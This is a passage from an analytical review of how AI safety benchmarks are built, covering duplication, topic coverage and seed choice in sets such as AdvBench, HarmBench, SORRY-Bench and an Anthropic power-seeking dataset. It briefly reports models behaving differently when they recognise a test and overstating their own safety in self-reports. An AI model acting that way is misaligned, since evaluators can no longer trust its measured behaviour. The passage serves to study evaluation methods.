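Until someone runs that experiment, audits of finished benchmarks are the closest substitute. An audit can show that a set is repetitive or favours some subjects over others, but rarely whether the seeds, the generator or a lack of filtering caused this.

### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured repetition in two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and *HarmBench* (2024). They scored the similarity of every pair of items within each dataset. An item counted as unique if its similarity to every other item was below a chosen threshold, and as duplicated otherwise. They repeated the count at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99.

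A score of 0.85 is hard to interpret alone, and researchers have no agreed threshold for calling two items near-identical. Golchin and Wetter therefore ran the same count on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as a baseline. They cut GSM8K to the size of each safety dataset because an item in a larger set is more likely to have a close match.

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the sample from GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Over 45% of AdvBench's items were still near-identical to another item at 0.95, and over 11% were at 0.99, where two texts are almost copies. HarmBench had much less duplication than AdvBench but more than GSM8K. At 0.85, 16% of its items had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K.

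These shares don't determine how many different requests AdvBench contains. At 0.85, about 57 of the 520 items are unique and the other 463 belong to groups of two or more. The number of different requests could therefore be as high as about 288, if all the groups were pairs, or as low as about 58, if the 463 items formed a single group. The lower figure is only slightly above the 50 seeds AdvBench started from.

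By Yi's version of the Good–Turing estimate, the 11% is also roughly the chance that one more item from the same loop would be unlike all 520 existing ones. The estimate is rough because the generator wrote ten items at a time, but it suggests that running the loop longer would have added little.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found similar repetition without a threshold, by counting 24 AdvBench items that ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that explained how to make bombs and refused everything else would therefore have an unsafe-response rate of 4.6%, compared with 0.2% for a model that helped only with a crime that appears once.

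Golchin and Wetter argue that this repetition makes models look safer than they are. Repetition reduces the effective sample size and gives some requests extra weight, but it makes models look safer only if they refuse the repeated requests more reliably than others. This is plausible, since the most repeated requests concern very familiar crimes. Golchin and Wetter also found that models' scores on both benchmarks depended heavily on openly harmful wording.

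### A hand-written set for comparison

HarmBench is a better comparison for AdvBench than GSM8K because it consists of harmful requests written by people. GSM8K consists of maths problems, which usually run to several sentences and have their own characters and objects, so they may differ more from one another than one-line commands do, whoever writes them.

According to *HarmBench*, its developers collected the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and GPT-4 condensed them into one summary. Guided by the summary, several of the developers then wrote requests by hand. They went through the list several times to remove or change requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. The benchmark has 510 items: 200 ordinary requests, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of background material, and 110 that come with an image.

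At the 0.85 threshold, 16% of the hand-written set had near-duplicates, compared with about 89% of the seed-expanded set. The order of the datasets doesn't depend on this threshold. For 85% of items to count as unique, the threshold must be 0.99 for AdvBench and 0.9 for HarmBench, but only 0.85 and 0.8 for their respective GSM8K samples.

The size of the gap is still weak evidence about seeds, because the two benchmarks differ in much more than who wrote them. AdvBench came from an older generator, with no reported filtering. HarmBench's developers reviewed their list repeatedly and deliberately included several kinds of request. Golchin and Wetter also compared AdvBench's items with one another, not with the 50 seeds, so we can't tell from their count how much of the repetition began in the seeds and how much the generator added.

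AdvBench is best seen as an example of expanding a seed set with almost no quality control. A filter like Self-Instruct's would have removed many of the near-duplicates but could not have filled gaps in the set.

*HarmBench* identifies one such gap. One of its authors searched Google for answers to 20 random items from each of three sets, and found them for 50% of the AdvBench items, 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, another model-written set, and 0% of HarmBench's requests with background material. These last requests ask the model to work on specific documents or facts, so a search engine is little help. They are arguably more worrying than requests for information that is easy to find online, and attacks succeeded considerably more often on them. The samples are small, but the difference between 50% and 0% is too large to attribute to chance.

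### Which subjects the benchmarks favour

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found uneven coverage of subject matter, which Golchin and Wetter left out of their audit because they think most developers already handle it well. Xie, Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort 3,656 items from ten earlier datasets into 44 kinds of harm. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes each had about three times as many items as self-harm. Crimes against animals and violations of personal data were also scarce.

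Some of the ten datasets were hand-written, so this imbalance is not unique to seed-and-expand. It is also not necessarily a mistake. In the chatbot logs that Yu and colleagues used, sexual content is so much more common than self-harm that a three-to-one ratio is much closer to equal numbers than to ordinary use. The imbalance is a problem mainly because nobody seems to have chosen it. Each team covered what it thought was important, and an evaluator who pools the datasets gets the combined result.

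Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, used embeddings to compare five more recent sets: AEGIS 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate, WildGuardMix and a set from the company GretelAI. They reduced each prompt's embedding to a point in two dimensions and grouped the points with k-means. They chose six clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.470, which indicates moderate separation. GPT-4 named each cluster based on a few of its prompts, with labels such as hate, self-harm, weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

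The five sets clearly differed in emphasis. GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. Two evaluators who used different sets could both say they had tested a model's safety, but they would have tested rather different things.

The number of clusters deserves less weight, since a second method of choosing it gave five. Bennion and colleagues also tried several combinations of embedding model, compression method and distance measure, and kept one whose silhouette score was among the highest, so the clusters look somewhat better separated than they would with an arbitrary choice. They accepted a confidence level of 85% instead of the usual 95% to include smaller datasets.

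Prompt length may explain part of the pattern, because an embedding can reflect length and style as well as subject. The two sets with the most distinctive subjects, GretelAI's and WildGuardMix, also have the longest prompts. Their medians are each over 700 characters, while those of the other three sets range from 55 to 136. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge this confound and warn that compressing the embeddings loses information.

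A more basic limitation is that the map can't reveal a harm missing from all five benchmarks, because it plots only their prompts. It can only show that one benchmark lacks something another has. If none of them covers stalking, for example, the map won't show a gap where stalking should be. GPT-4 also chose the cluster names from AEGIS 2.0's own list of harms and never used the option of answering "other".

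### How benchmarks inherit from one another

Shared gaps are likely because many benchmarks share material. AdvBench in particular has been a source for several later sets:

| Benchmark | Items | Material from earlier sets |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 | 200 items modelled on existing sets, including AdvBench and a 2023 red-teaming competition |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 92 items, including 25 from AdvBench |
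| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 items from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the same competition |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 26 items identical to earlier ones, and 75 with more than 80% word overlap |

After criticizing AdvBench, Souly and colleagues built their own benchmark, StrongREJECT. They wrote or generated 221 of its items themselves and selected the other 92 from seven sources with 1,311 items in total. Their filter removed requests that were too similar to a longer one, too vague to judge, or impossible to answer. The 92 selected items include 25 of AdvBench's 520, or about 5%.

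Seed-and-expand may not explain that low figure, because the other sources don't show a simple divide between human-written and model-written requests. MaliciousInstruct, which a jailbroken version of ChatGPT wrote, contributed 12 of its 100 items, while a hand-written set of 40 contributed three. AdvBench's short commands were also at a disadvantage, because the filter kept only the longest request in each group of similar ones.

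Souly and colleagues tested the requests on nine popular models and kept only those that models refused. This filter suits their purpose of testing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. But it removes the dangerous requests that models already answer, which an ordinary safety test most needs to find. Souly and colleagues also left out details of child abuse, torture and murder so that other researchers could publish results without much risk.

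*JailbreakBench* reports results separately for items from each source. It tests four attacks on four models, which gives 16 comparisons between the 55 new items and the 18 from AdvBench. The attacks succeeded less often on the new items in ten comparisons. For example, one attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded on 65% of the new items and 89% of those from AdvBench. The attacks succeeded more often on the new items in two comparisons, and did not succeed on either set in the other four.

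The developers think the difference probably comes from the mix of subjects, since the new items fill categories that older sets neglected. With only 18 AdvBench items, a single success moves the rate by almost six percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful. The source of the items changed how unsafe the models looked, but in this small sample no two models swapped order between the new and the AdvBench items under any of the four attacks.

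Most checks look only for identical text, so it is easy to underestimate how much benchmarks inherit from one another. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench, StrongREJECT and a fifth benchmark, and removed only 27 duplicates, leaving 1,946. The 25 items that StrongREJECT took from AdvBench could account for nearly all of the duplicates. This check would not flag HarmBench's 200 items modelled on older ones, so an evaluator who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the five sets are almost independent.

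Some researchers now consider how their datasets are related when interpreting results. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) compares the 250 AdvBench requests used for training with HarmBench, which is used for testing. The researchers found no identical prompts but did find related intentions, and they did not call the two sets fully independent. *REACT* (2026), a study of how to steer a model's reasoning, treats results on a set derived from SORRY-Bench as weaker evidence because that set shares origins with its other data. It mainly uses StrongREJECT to test whether the method generalizes. This precaution is sensible, but the separation may be incomplete because StrongREJECT was one of the sources for SORRY-Bench.

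Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence when they share items. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, two of the five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, took items from AdvBench. A researcher who gets the same result on all three benchmarks has tested some of the same requests more than once, so the results are not three independent confirmations.

### Fixed quotas in SORRY-Bench

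Xie and colleagues set quotas to correct the imbalance they had found. SORRY-Bench has ten requests for each of its 44 kinds of harm. Nine graduate students and researchers took about five categories each. They selected and edited suitable items from the 3,656 existing ones, and wrote new requests where those ran out. Self-harm therefore gets as many items as fraud, regardless of which topics earlier developers favored or their models generated most often.

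Xie and colleagues checked how much they had reused by computing the Jaccard similarity between each request and every old item, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. On average, the closest old item scored 44.5%. That supports their claim that most of the wording is new, but the same request can be made in entirely new words.

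Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench's list of harms by combining the categories of the ten earlier datasets and splitting the vaguest ones. They then sorted the datasets' items into the list and revised it whenever an item did not fit. A harm that none of the ten datasets mentioned was unlikely to make the list, so SORRY-Bench does more to correct the proportions of earlier benchmarks than to add new kinds of harm.

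Equal quotas also make a topic's weight depend on how many categories it is divided into. Nineteen of the 44 categories concern crimes and similar wrongs, and five concern hate speech. The other 20 cover "potentially inappropriate topics", such as promoting a religion, and advice that a model may not be qualified to give. These 20 make up 45% of the score, although AI companies disagree about whether models should refuse many of the requests in them. For example, OpenAI's guidelines allow advice on adult content, but Anthropic's don't. A model could therefore have a fairly high unsafe-response rate without helping anyone commit a crime. The results for individual categories would show this, but each category has only ten items, so a single reply changes its rate by ten percentage points.

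The base requests in SORRY-Bench also have a uniform style. Xie and colleagues criticize AdvBench for phrasing every request as a command, since models may respond differently to questions. Yet they rewrote all 440 of their own requests as commands and excluded any whose intention was ambiguous. They wanted to vary style separately, so they produced 20 further versions of each request, including slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments, coded text and five other languages. The 8,800 added items vary greatly in form but are all versions of the same 440 requests.

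### Scientific terms in SoSBench

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different gap, in dangerous requests that require scientific knowledge. It has 500 requests in each of six fields: biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Its seeds are terms rather than complete requests, and come from official rules about hazards. For chemistry, experts selected the substances with the highest rating for both flammability and instability in a fire-safety standard.

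The construction then went as follows:

1. The developers looked up other names for each term in scientific databases, so that one explosive might appear under its common abbreviation, its systematic name or its chemical formula.
2. They put the terms into sentence templates. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from AdvBench by searching for words such as "bomb" and "fire".
3. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the resulting requests, with a random selection of other harmful requests as examples.
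4. Three small models answered each new request, and a fourth model judged whether any of the answers were harmful.
5. The program kept returning to terms for which it did not yet have a request that all three small models answered harmfully.

The seed list draws on a regulation, which explicitly names obscure controlled substances that a generator is unlikely to reach from fifty general examples. Anyone can also compare the list with the regulation to see what is missing. In SoSBench, GPT-5's responses broke safety policies for 10.4% of the physics requests and 41.8% of the pharmacology requests. Both sets were built and scored the same way, so a benchmark limited to physics would have made GPT-5 look much safer.

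The sentences around the terms come from fewer sources. Some of the templates come from AdvBench, so the way a model phrased criminal requests in 2023 could persist in a 2025 benchmark about science. One model then rewrote everything. Using different names for the same substance is a useful test of whether a model recognizes it, but doesn't add new kinds of misuse.

Jiang and colleagues say that SoSBench is more diverse than AdvBench and StrongREJECT. Their evidence is a t-SNE map of 300 embeddings from each set, on which SoSBench's points cover a wider area. This method preserves which points are close neighbours but, as Bennion and colleagues note, represents relationships over longer distances poorly, so the area a set covers is a poor measure of its range. Technical vocabulary could also spread the points out even if the requests were otherwise alike. The map does make it plausible that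 SoSBench contains material the older sets lack, as one would expect from its seeds.

A 300-item version of SoSBench, made by drawing 50 requests at random from each of its six fields, ranked the models almost identically to the full 3,000-item version. Scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997. The other 2,700 items make the estimates more precise but barely affect the comparison between models. Because both versions cover the same six fields, this result can't show what would happen if the developers added a seventh.

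### Choosing seeds by how models respond

SoSBench excludes requests that none of the small models answered harmfully, on the assumption that stronger models would probably also refuse them or not know the answer. This filter removes unproductive items, but it also raises the unsafe-response rate, because at least one model has already answered each remaining request harmfully. GPT-4.1 violated policy on 50.3% of SoSBench requests, while similar models can score as low as 0% on AdvBench. Part of that gap comes from the filter and part from a different scorer, so the gap greatly overstates the effect of the scientific subjects alone.

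In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues also chose requests by how models responded, but with a different aim. They wanted requests that are truly hazardous but that most models handle safely, so that an attack has safe behaviour to break down. MLCommons is an industry and research consortium that also maintains AILuminate, a general safety benchmark.

The developers began with about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts and gave them to 12 AI systems. Within each hazard category, they dropped every prompt that fewer than two systems had answered unsafely. They ranked the rest by how many systems had answered safely and kept the top 75. Two reviewers then picked 24 of the 75, preferring requests that were short, direct, grammatically clear and easy to rewrite as attacks. This gave 264 seeds across 11 categories. The developers tested each seed unchanged,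 and again after rewriting it with known jailbreak methods.

This procedure has clear advantages over a loop like AdvBench's. Every hazard has the same number of seeds, a person has read each seed, and at least two systems have given a harmful answer to it. The selection rules are public, but the attacks and rewritten prompts are private so that developers can't train their models on them.

But the rules also favour short, plain requests. Reviewers would probably choose a blunt one-line command over a long message that mixes a dangerous question with details of a family dispute, even if real users send more of the long messages. AILuminate was already a narrow source in this respect, since it is one of the sets with short prompts in Bennion and colleagues' comparison. The reviewers preferred brevity because an attack is easier to apply consistently to a simple sentence, but as a result the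 benchmark measures how well attacks work on plain requests.

Seed selection also affects the scores before any attack. On the unmodified seeds, the eight systems in the final test gave unsafe responses 11.08% of the time. This figure can't be used to estimate their failure rate on AILuminate as a whole, because the developers had left out both the prompts that almost every system handled safely and those that many systems failed. The benchmark's main result, the increase to 18.65% under attack, is more robust because both figures come from the same seeds, but the increase might be larger or smaller for the excluded prompts.

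The rewriting also expands the seed set, and it has the same limit as the 8,800 variations in SORRY-Bench. However many attacks the developers apply to the seeds for one hazard, they are still testing 24 underlying requests. If a system's true unsafe-response rate is 10%, the margin of error from 24 independent requests is about ±12 percentage points. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the sample of seeds is relatively small. They include this and the error rate of their automated scorer among their reasons for not publishing each system's results by hazard.

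## Human-written and model-written questions on the same behaviour

In a 2022 Anthropic dataset, people and a language model both wrote questions about the same list of behaviours. This allows a closer comparison than AdvBench and HarmBench, which differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of authorship.

### The 2022 questions

Perez and colleagues published the dataset with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Its Advanced AI Risk section has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. Three categories concern a desire for power, wealth or survival. Three test whether a model would accept a change to its goals. Another three test whether it would cooperate with other AI systems, its own earlier or later versions, or exact copies of itself. Five test what a model knows about itself, such as whether it has internet access. The last two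 cover short-term thinking and a philosophical puzzle about prediction.

Crowd workers wrote about a third of the questions. An early internal version of Claude wrote the rest, working from 160 examples by Anthropic's researchers, and crowd workers spot-checked the results. This seed-and-expand method produced about 100 questions per seed. Each call to the model produced one question. A model also wrote the answer key, using a separate call to decide which answer showed the behaviour.

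### Asking a model about itself

A typical power-seeking question asks whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without a human double-checking it. The model replies with a single letter, and its score is the share of questions on which it picks the power-seeking option. Scoring is simple because nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. But picking the power-seeking letter is only a self-description, whereas a model that explains how to build a bomb has done the thing being tested.

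Models' descriptions of their own behaviour are weak evidence of how they act. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how they would act in nine evaluations. Predictions from a plain description of the situation correlated at only 0.04 with measured behaviour. The models also expected less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. In *AgentHabit* (2026), models picked "explicit admission" as their usual way of handling a mistake in 96.4% of responses, but it appeared in only 22.9% of observed cases.

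*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reaches the less pessimistic conclusion that self-reports can match behaviour when the questions concern one specific behaviour, the test follows in the same session, and the behaviour doesn't depend much on context. Questions about resisting shutdown or gaining influence over a government rarely meet the last two conditions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) add that a choice between two sentences may not predict what agents do, because agents receive long, messy inputs and act through tools. They consider this an open empirical question.

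This limits what we can learn from the dataset about harmful-request benchmarks. Rewording a question about a model's preferences probably changes the answer more easily than rewording a request for bomb-making instructions changes a refusal. If so, the differences between human-written and model-written questions would be larger in this dataset than in one like AdvBench.

### What the 2024 reanalysis found

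Dev and Hobbhahn (2024), in *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, gave human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both now long out of date. The rates at which the models chose the risky answer differed between the two kinds of question by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The rates should be about equal if both kinds measure the same tendency equally well. The largest gap was for power-seeking. Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so two evaluators who each used one kind would have reached opposite conclusions about Haiku.

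The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories, although an appendix gives the number as 15. This test compared four runs on the same questions, so it can't show whether new questions by the same writers would differ in the same way. Still, the average differences are too large to be sampling error. If the questions are spread evenly across categories, each category has about 510 human-written and 1,020 model-written ones. For independent questions, the 95% margin on the difference between the two groups' rates is at most about ±5 percentage points.

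The 63-point gap is more doubtful, because it could be mostly a labelling error. Dev and Hobbhahn also found that the entire answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted, so that the cautious answer counted as the risky one. They don't say whether they corrected the keys before calculating the rates. If only one of the two power-seeking keys was inverted and nobody had corrected it, Haiku's true rates would be either 25% and 12% or 75% and 88%, and the gap would be 13 points. Haiku's average gap over all 16 categories would then fall from 23 points to about 20, and further if the wealth-seeking result had the same fault, but it would still be large.

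Other faults were less systematic. Some generated answers carried labels such as "PICK THIS" or "CORRECT", some items contained stray tags or lacked a question, and some identical questions appeared more than ten times. The layout also differed by writer. Human-written questions had uniform headings, ended with "Answer:" and sometimes offered as many as eight choices, while model-written ones had varied headings, never ended with "Answer:" and always offered two choices. A model guessing at random would pick the risky answer half the time with two choices, but an eighth of the time if it were one of eight.

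Layout also makes the embedding results hard to interpret. Dev and Hobbhahn turned each question and its answer choices into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, then compressed the embeddings to a two-dimensional map. A simple classifier that draws a straight line between groups could tell human-written from model-written questions with 99% accuracy. When they asked a language model to explain the separation, it suggested differences in formality, readability, real-world context and topics such as politics and the economy. But they found it hard to tell randomly chosen questions apart themselves. A consistent ending such as "Answer:" might account for some of the separation. Two sets can also be perfectly separable and equally varied, so the 99% accuracy is not evidence that either set is narrow.

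### Which questions were better?

In a course project earlier in 2024, Dev treated the human-written questions as a "gold standard" and described the model-written questions' differences as departures from it. The later work with Hobbhahn dropped that assumption, partly because GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the model-written questions higher. On a scale from 1 to 10, they averaged 8.1, compared with 7.5 for the researchers' 160 examples and 7.2 for the crowd workers' questions.

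The scoring instructions explain part of this order. A sound question that directly asks for a preference could score only 7, while one that proposes an action in a realistic situation could score 8 or more, and the generator may have written more scenarios. Judges may also prefer model-written text. *HREF* (2024) found that every judging model strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones, although it compared answers, not test questions. A difference of 0.9 points under one set of instructions is also weak evidence, since *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions moved measured rates of harmful replies by up to 24.2 percentage points.

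People have shown a similar preference, though. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, recruited 16 language researchers to compare human-written and model-written reading tests. For one test, the researchers judged 64.5% of the generated questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For the other, they judged 81.2% and 78.1% valid. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the generated material being simpler and following the guidelines more closely. So the generated safety questions were quite possibly tidier, but that doesn't mean they covered more.

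### How the repair worked

Dev and Hobbhahn then generated new questions. Their method kept Anthropic's description of each behaviour but changed most of the rest:

1. They put five hand-written examples into each prompt.
2. They added one of 15 instructions on framing, chosen at random, such as setting the question in a historical period or giving the model a profession.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote 40 questions in one call, in a fixed layout, and marked the answer that showed the behaviour.
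4. A judge model scored the questions, and the program discarded any below 7.

The average gap from the human-written questions fell to 2–3 points with a newer generator and Anthropic's original examples, but only after the prompts also told the generator to write about topics taken from the human-written questions. A program had grouped the words in those questions into a few recurring themes, including supervision, the US presidency and the appeal of power.

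The final dataset had about 180 questions per category. If the matched version had a similar number, two equally good sets would differ by about three points through chance alone, so the 2–3 point gap is effectively zero.

The drop in separability from 99% to 70% is harder to interpret. With equal numbers of generated and human-written questions, guessing would give 50%. But with 180 generated questions and 510 human-written ones, a classifier that always answered "human" would be right 74% of the time. Without knowing the proportions, we can't tell whether the 70% reflects a real difference.

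Dev and Hobbhahn left the topics out of their final dataset to encourage variety and avoid copying the crowd workers' preoccupations. The final dataset's measured diversity hardly differed from that of the original generated questions. The volume ratio rose by 2.9% on average and the entropy score fell by 1%, with gains in some categories and losses in others. They had cut the original sets to the same size, which makes the comparison fairer. However, the entropy scores had little room to improve, because the highest possible score with 180 questions and 1,024 numbers per embedding is about 0.75, and most sets scored around 0.65.

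Stray tags and irregular headings may also have inflated the original questions' scores by spreading out their embeddings. A cleaner set with the same score could therefore be more varied in content. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini tried to give the most and the least risky answer to every question. For most categories, the new questions allowed a wider range of answers than the old ones, so they were better at distinguishing cautious models from risky ones. Showing that the generated questions were narrow would require comparing their variety with that of the human-written ones, which neither check does.

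### What caused the gap?

The reanalysis is tempting evidence that a small seed set distorts a benchmark, but at least five explanations fit some of the results. Each predicts that a different change would close the gap:

| Explanation | Change that should close the gap |
|---|---|
| The 160 examples were too narrow | Broader examples or added topics, with the same generator |
| The 2022 generator was weak | A newer generator, with the same examples |
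| The layouts differed | The same questions in one layout |
| The human-written questions were biased | Steering the generator towards the crowd workers' topics |
| The questions or keys were faulty | Correcting the keys and removing bad questions |

The repair made several of these changes at once, so we can't attribute its success to any one of them. The most informative detail is that the topics were necessary. If the old generator or the layout had been the whole problem, a newer model writing in a fixed layout should have matched the human-written questions without any topics. Dev and Hobbhahn don't report the gap for that version, which may have been 4 points or 15, so we can't tell how much the topics contributed.

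Faulty questions certainly contributed to the gap, and a modern generator is much less likely to write "PICK THIS" beside an answer. But they probably don't explain the whole gap, because only two categories had inverted keys and Dev and Hobbhahn call the hints rare. Layout could matter more. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that measurements of gender bias were unstable when the prompts varied. Putting all 24,500 original questions into one layout and asking them again would test this directly and take little compute.

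The topic result can't separate the two remaining explanations, narrow seeds and human bias. Adding the crowd workers' topics would close the gap whether the generated questions had missed important subjects or the crowd workers had written too much about their own interests. The topics suggest some of each. Supervision is central to whether an AI system seeks power, so a test that neglected it would be missing an important subject. The US presidency seems more likely to reflect the interests of American crowd workers.

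The 160 examples alone did not determine the outcome, since the originals were still in use when the gap closed. Adding a short list of topics was enough to change what the generator wrote. But topics are also a kind of seed, so this change is decent evidence that adding seeds can change a result. It is weaker evidence that the original seeds caused the gap, because the same topics might have worked just as well with the 2022 generator or failed completely.

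Researchers could learn more from the existing questions by putting them all in the same layout and counting how many in each set have a close neighbour in the other. If the generated set were narrow, most of its questions would have human-written neighbours, but many human-written questions would have no generated ones. The pattern would be reversed if the crowd workers' set were the narrow one. For now, the data suggest a mixture of different subjects and poor quality control, so the 63-point gap should not be quoted as an effect of narrow seeds.

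### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest parallel is Gill and colleagues' work on reading tests. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. They gave the original and generated versions to five models. The generated versions were generally easier. GPT-4o, for example, scored 61.7 on the original DROP questions and 84.8 on the generated ones.

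The two versions of DROP ranked the models in the same order, giving a Kendall's tau of 1 (a reversed order would give -1). For the main CondaQA scores, tau was -0.2, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. The samples were small and several models had similar scores, so some of that movement is probably chance. Gill and colleagues relied mainly on detailed instructions and filters instead of expanding a pool of examples. A gap between human-written and model-written tests can therefore arise without narrow seeds, which weakens the case for blaming them in the 2022 dataset.

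The choice of generator can also affect a result because models can have an advantage on benchmarks they wrote themselves, as *Silencer* (2025) found. Claude wrote the 2022 questions, and the gap was larger for Haiku than for GPT-3.5, but most of these questions have no correct answer, so it is unclear what an advantage would mean. Newer generators may differ less. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that each model family showed the same patterns whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 had written the scenarios. This is only modest reassurance, because the two generators wrote about different subjects.

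Researchers still use the 2022 questions. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) used four of the categories, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, to test a way of steering a model's behaviour. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took most of its test data from the human-written part. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) used the survival questions and dropped those with more than two choices, which removes one difference in layout. Results from different parts of the dataset may not be comparable. Anyone using the power-seeking or wealth-seeking questions should check the answer keys first.

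A rerun on current models would also have to account for models that recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic warns that many capable models do this and adjust their behaviour. If a model recognises both human-written and model-written questions as tests and gives the cautious answer every time, the gap between its results on the two sets will vanish, even if the questions are as different as they were in 2022.

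## Whether new seeds change the verdict on models

If narrow seeds mislead evaluators, new seeds should sometimes change which models look safe. Several developers have rebuilt safety tests from different material and scored the same models on both versions, and the models' ranking often changed. But the developers also changed other things, such as the generator, the scorer or the way they selected items, so isolating the effect of the seeds takes some work.

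### Requests built from recorded incidents

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, describe a system that generates a fresh test each time it runs. For safety, its main source is AIAAIC, a public database of incidents involving AI and algorithms. Real incidents are attractive as seeds because they don't depend on what one research team happens to think of. The system works like this:

1. A model proposes kinds of harm and retrieves related material from the source.
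2. It writes requests based on that material. The system also produces mutations, which are altered versions of requests that should keep the same harmful intent.
3. Automatic checks remove requests that are off topic, wrongly labelled or badly written.
4. Three small models answer the remaining requests, and the results steer the next round towards topics on which models disagree.
5. After eight rounds, a second group of models answers everything in the pool. The system then selects a final set for difficulty, variety, novelty and, above all, how well each request separates models from one another.

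The final safety test has 1,768 requests from a pool of 4,656. Deniz and colleagues ran it on 24 models and compared the results with those on aiXamine, a leaderboard that averages nine older, fixed tests.

The gap between the safest and least safe models grew from 14.1 percentage points on the old leaderboard to 47.7 on the new test, where safe replies ranged from 99.4% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 51.7% for Llama 3.3-70B. GPT-4o fell from 97.3% to 68.0%. The new ranking also seemed unrelated to the old one. Kendall's tau was -0.016, which means about half of all pairs of models swapped places.

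Much of that disagreement comes from the old leaderboard, which combines two kinds of test. Seven of its nine tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two run a moderation filter over the model's output, and models that scored higher on the new test tended to score lower on these two. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models that refuse many requests give the filters little text to score. It isn't obvious why that would lower a safety score, since a short refusal contains nothing harmful to flag. When they used only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.84), so the two rankings ordered about one pair of models in six differently.

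One model family also strongly affects the result. The five Qwen 3.5 models took the bottom five places on the old leaderboard and places three to seven on the new test. Closely related models tend to change rank together, so these five are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Without them, tau for the other 19 models is about 0.26, based on the published scores and still using the mixed average.

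### What agreement between runs can't reveal

Deniz and colleagues generated the safety test three times, and the three versions ranked the models almost identically. They report a stability of 0.966, defined as (1 + tau)/2, so the average tau was about 0.93 and about 3% of pairs of models changed order between runs.

The requests differed between runs. The average cosine distance from a request in one run to its nearest neighbour in another was 0.41, much too large for near-duplicates. The ranking therefore depended very little on the particular requests, as long as the source, generator and selection rules stayed the same. The wide spread of scores helped keep the ranking stable, because small random errors rarely reorder models that are several points apart.

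This agreement is good evidence that the test is precise, but it can't reveal a gap that all the runs share. If the source contains nothing about pressuring an elderly relative to change a will, every run will lack such requests, and a model that handles them badly will score too high by the same amount each time.

The same applies to any seed-and-expand benchmark. If a team runs its loop three times with the same 50 seeds and gets the same ranking each time, it has learned that 520 items are enough to measure whatever the loop generates from those seeds. The team needs a test made from other seeds to find out whether the original seeds are adequate.

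### Why incidents can't take all the credit

The tau of 0.670 better estimates how much the new test reordered the models, but the incident database is only one of several differences between the old tests and the new one.

The selection of items is probably the most important of the others. If a share *p* of the models in the second group handles a request safely, the system measures how well the request separates models as

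*p*(1 − *p*)

This score is 0.25 when half of the models respond safely and 0 when all of them do, and it has the largest weight in the final selection. Selecting requests this way will spread models out wherever the requests come from, so the increase from 14.1 to 47.7 points does not measure new subject matter. When Deniz and colleagues drew requests at random from the pool, 85% of pairs of models still differed by more than one point, compared with 94% in the selected set. But the pool came from eight rounds of steering towards difficult requests, so selection affected the random versions too.

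The scorer changed too, because each older test has its own, while a single model judged all the replies to the new test. When Deniz and colleagues rescored the replies with a second judge, the average safety rate rose from 75% to 96%, although the models ranked similarly (tau = 0.865). This comparison deserves little weight, because the paper reports two very different rates for some models under the first judge. Gemma-3-27B, for example, has a safety rate of 85.5% in the main results and 13.5% in the comparison of judges.

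Besides incidents, the generator drew on existing collections of red-teaming prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful replies. The new benchmark may therefore contain some material from older ones.

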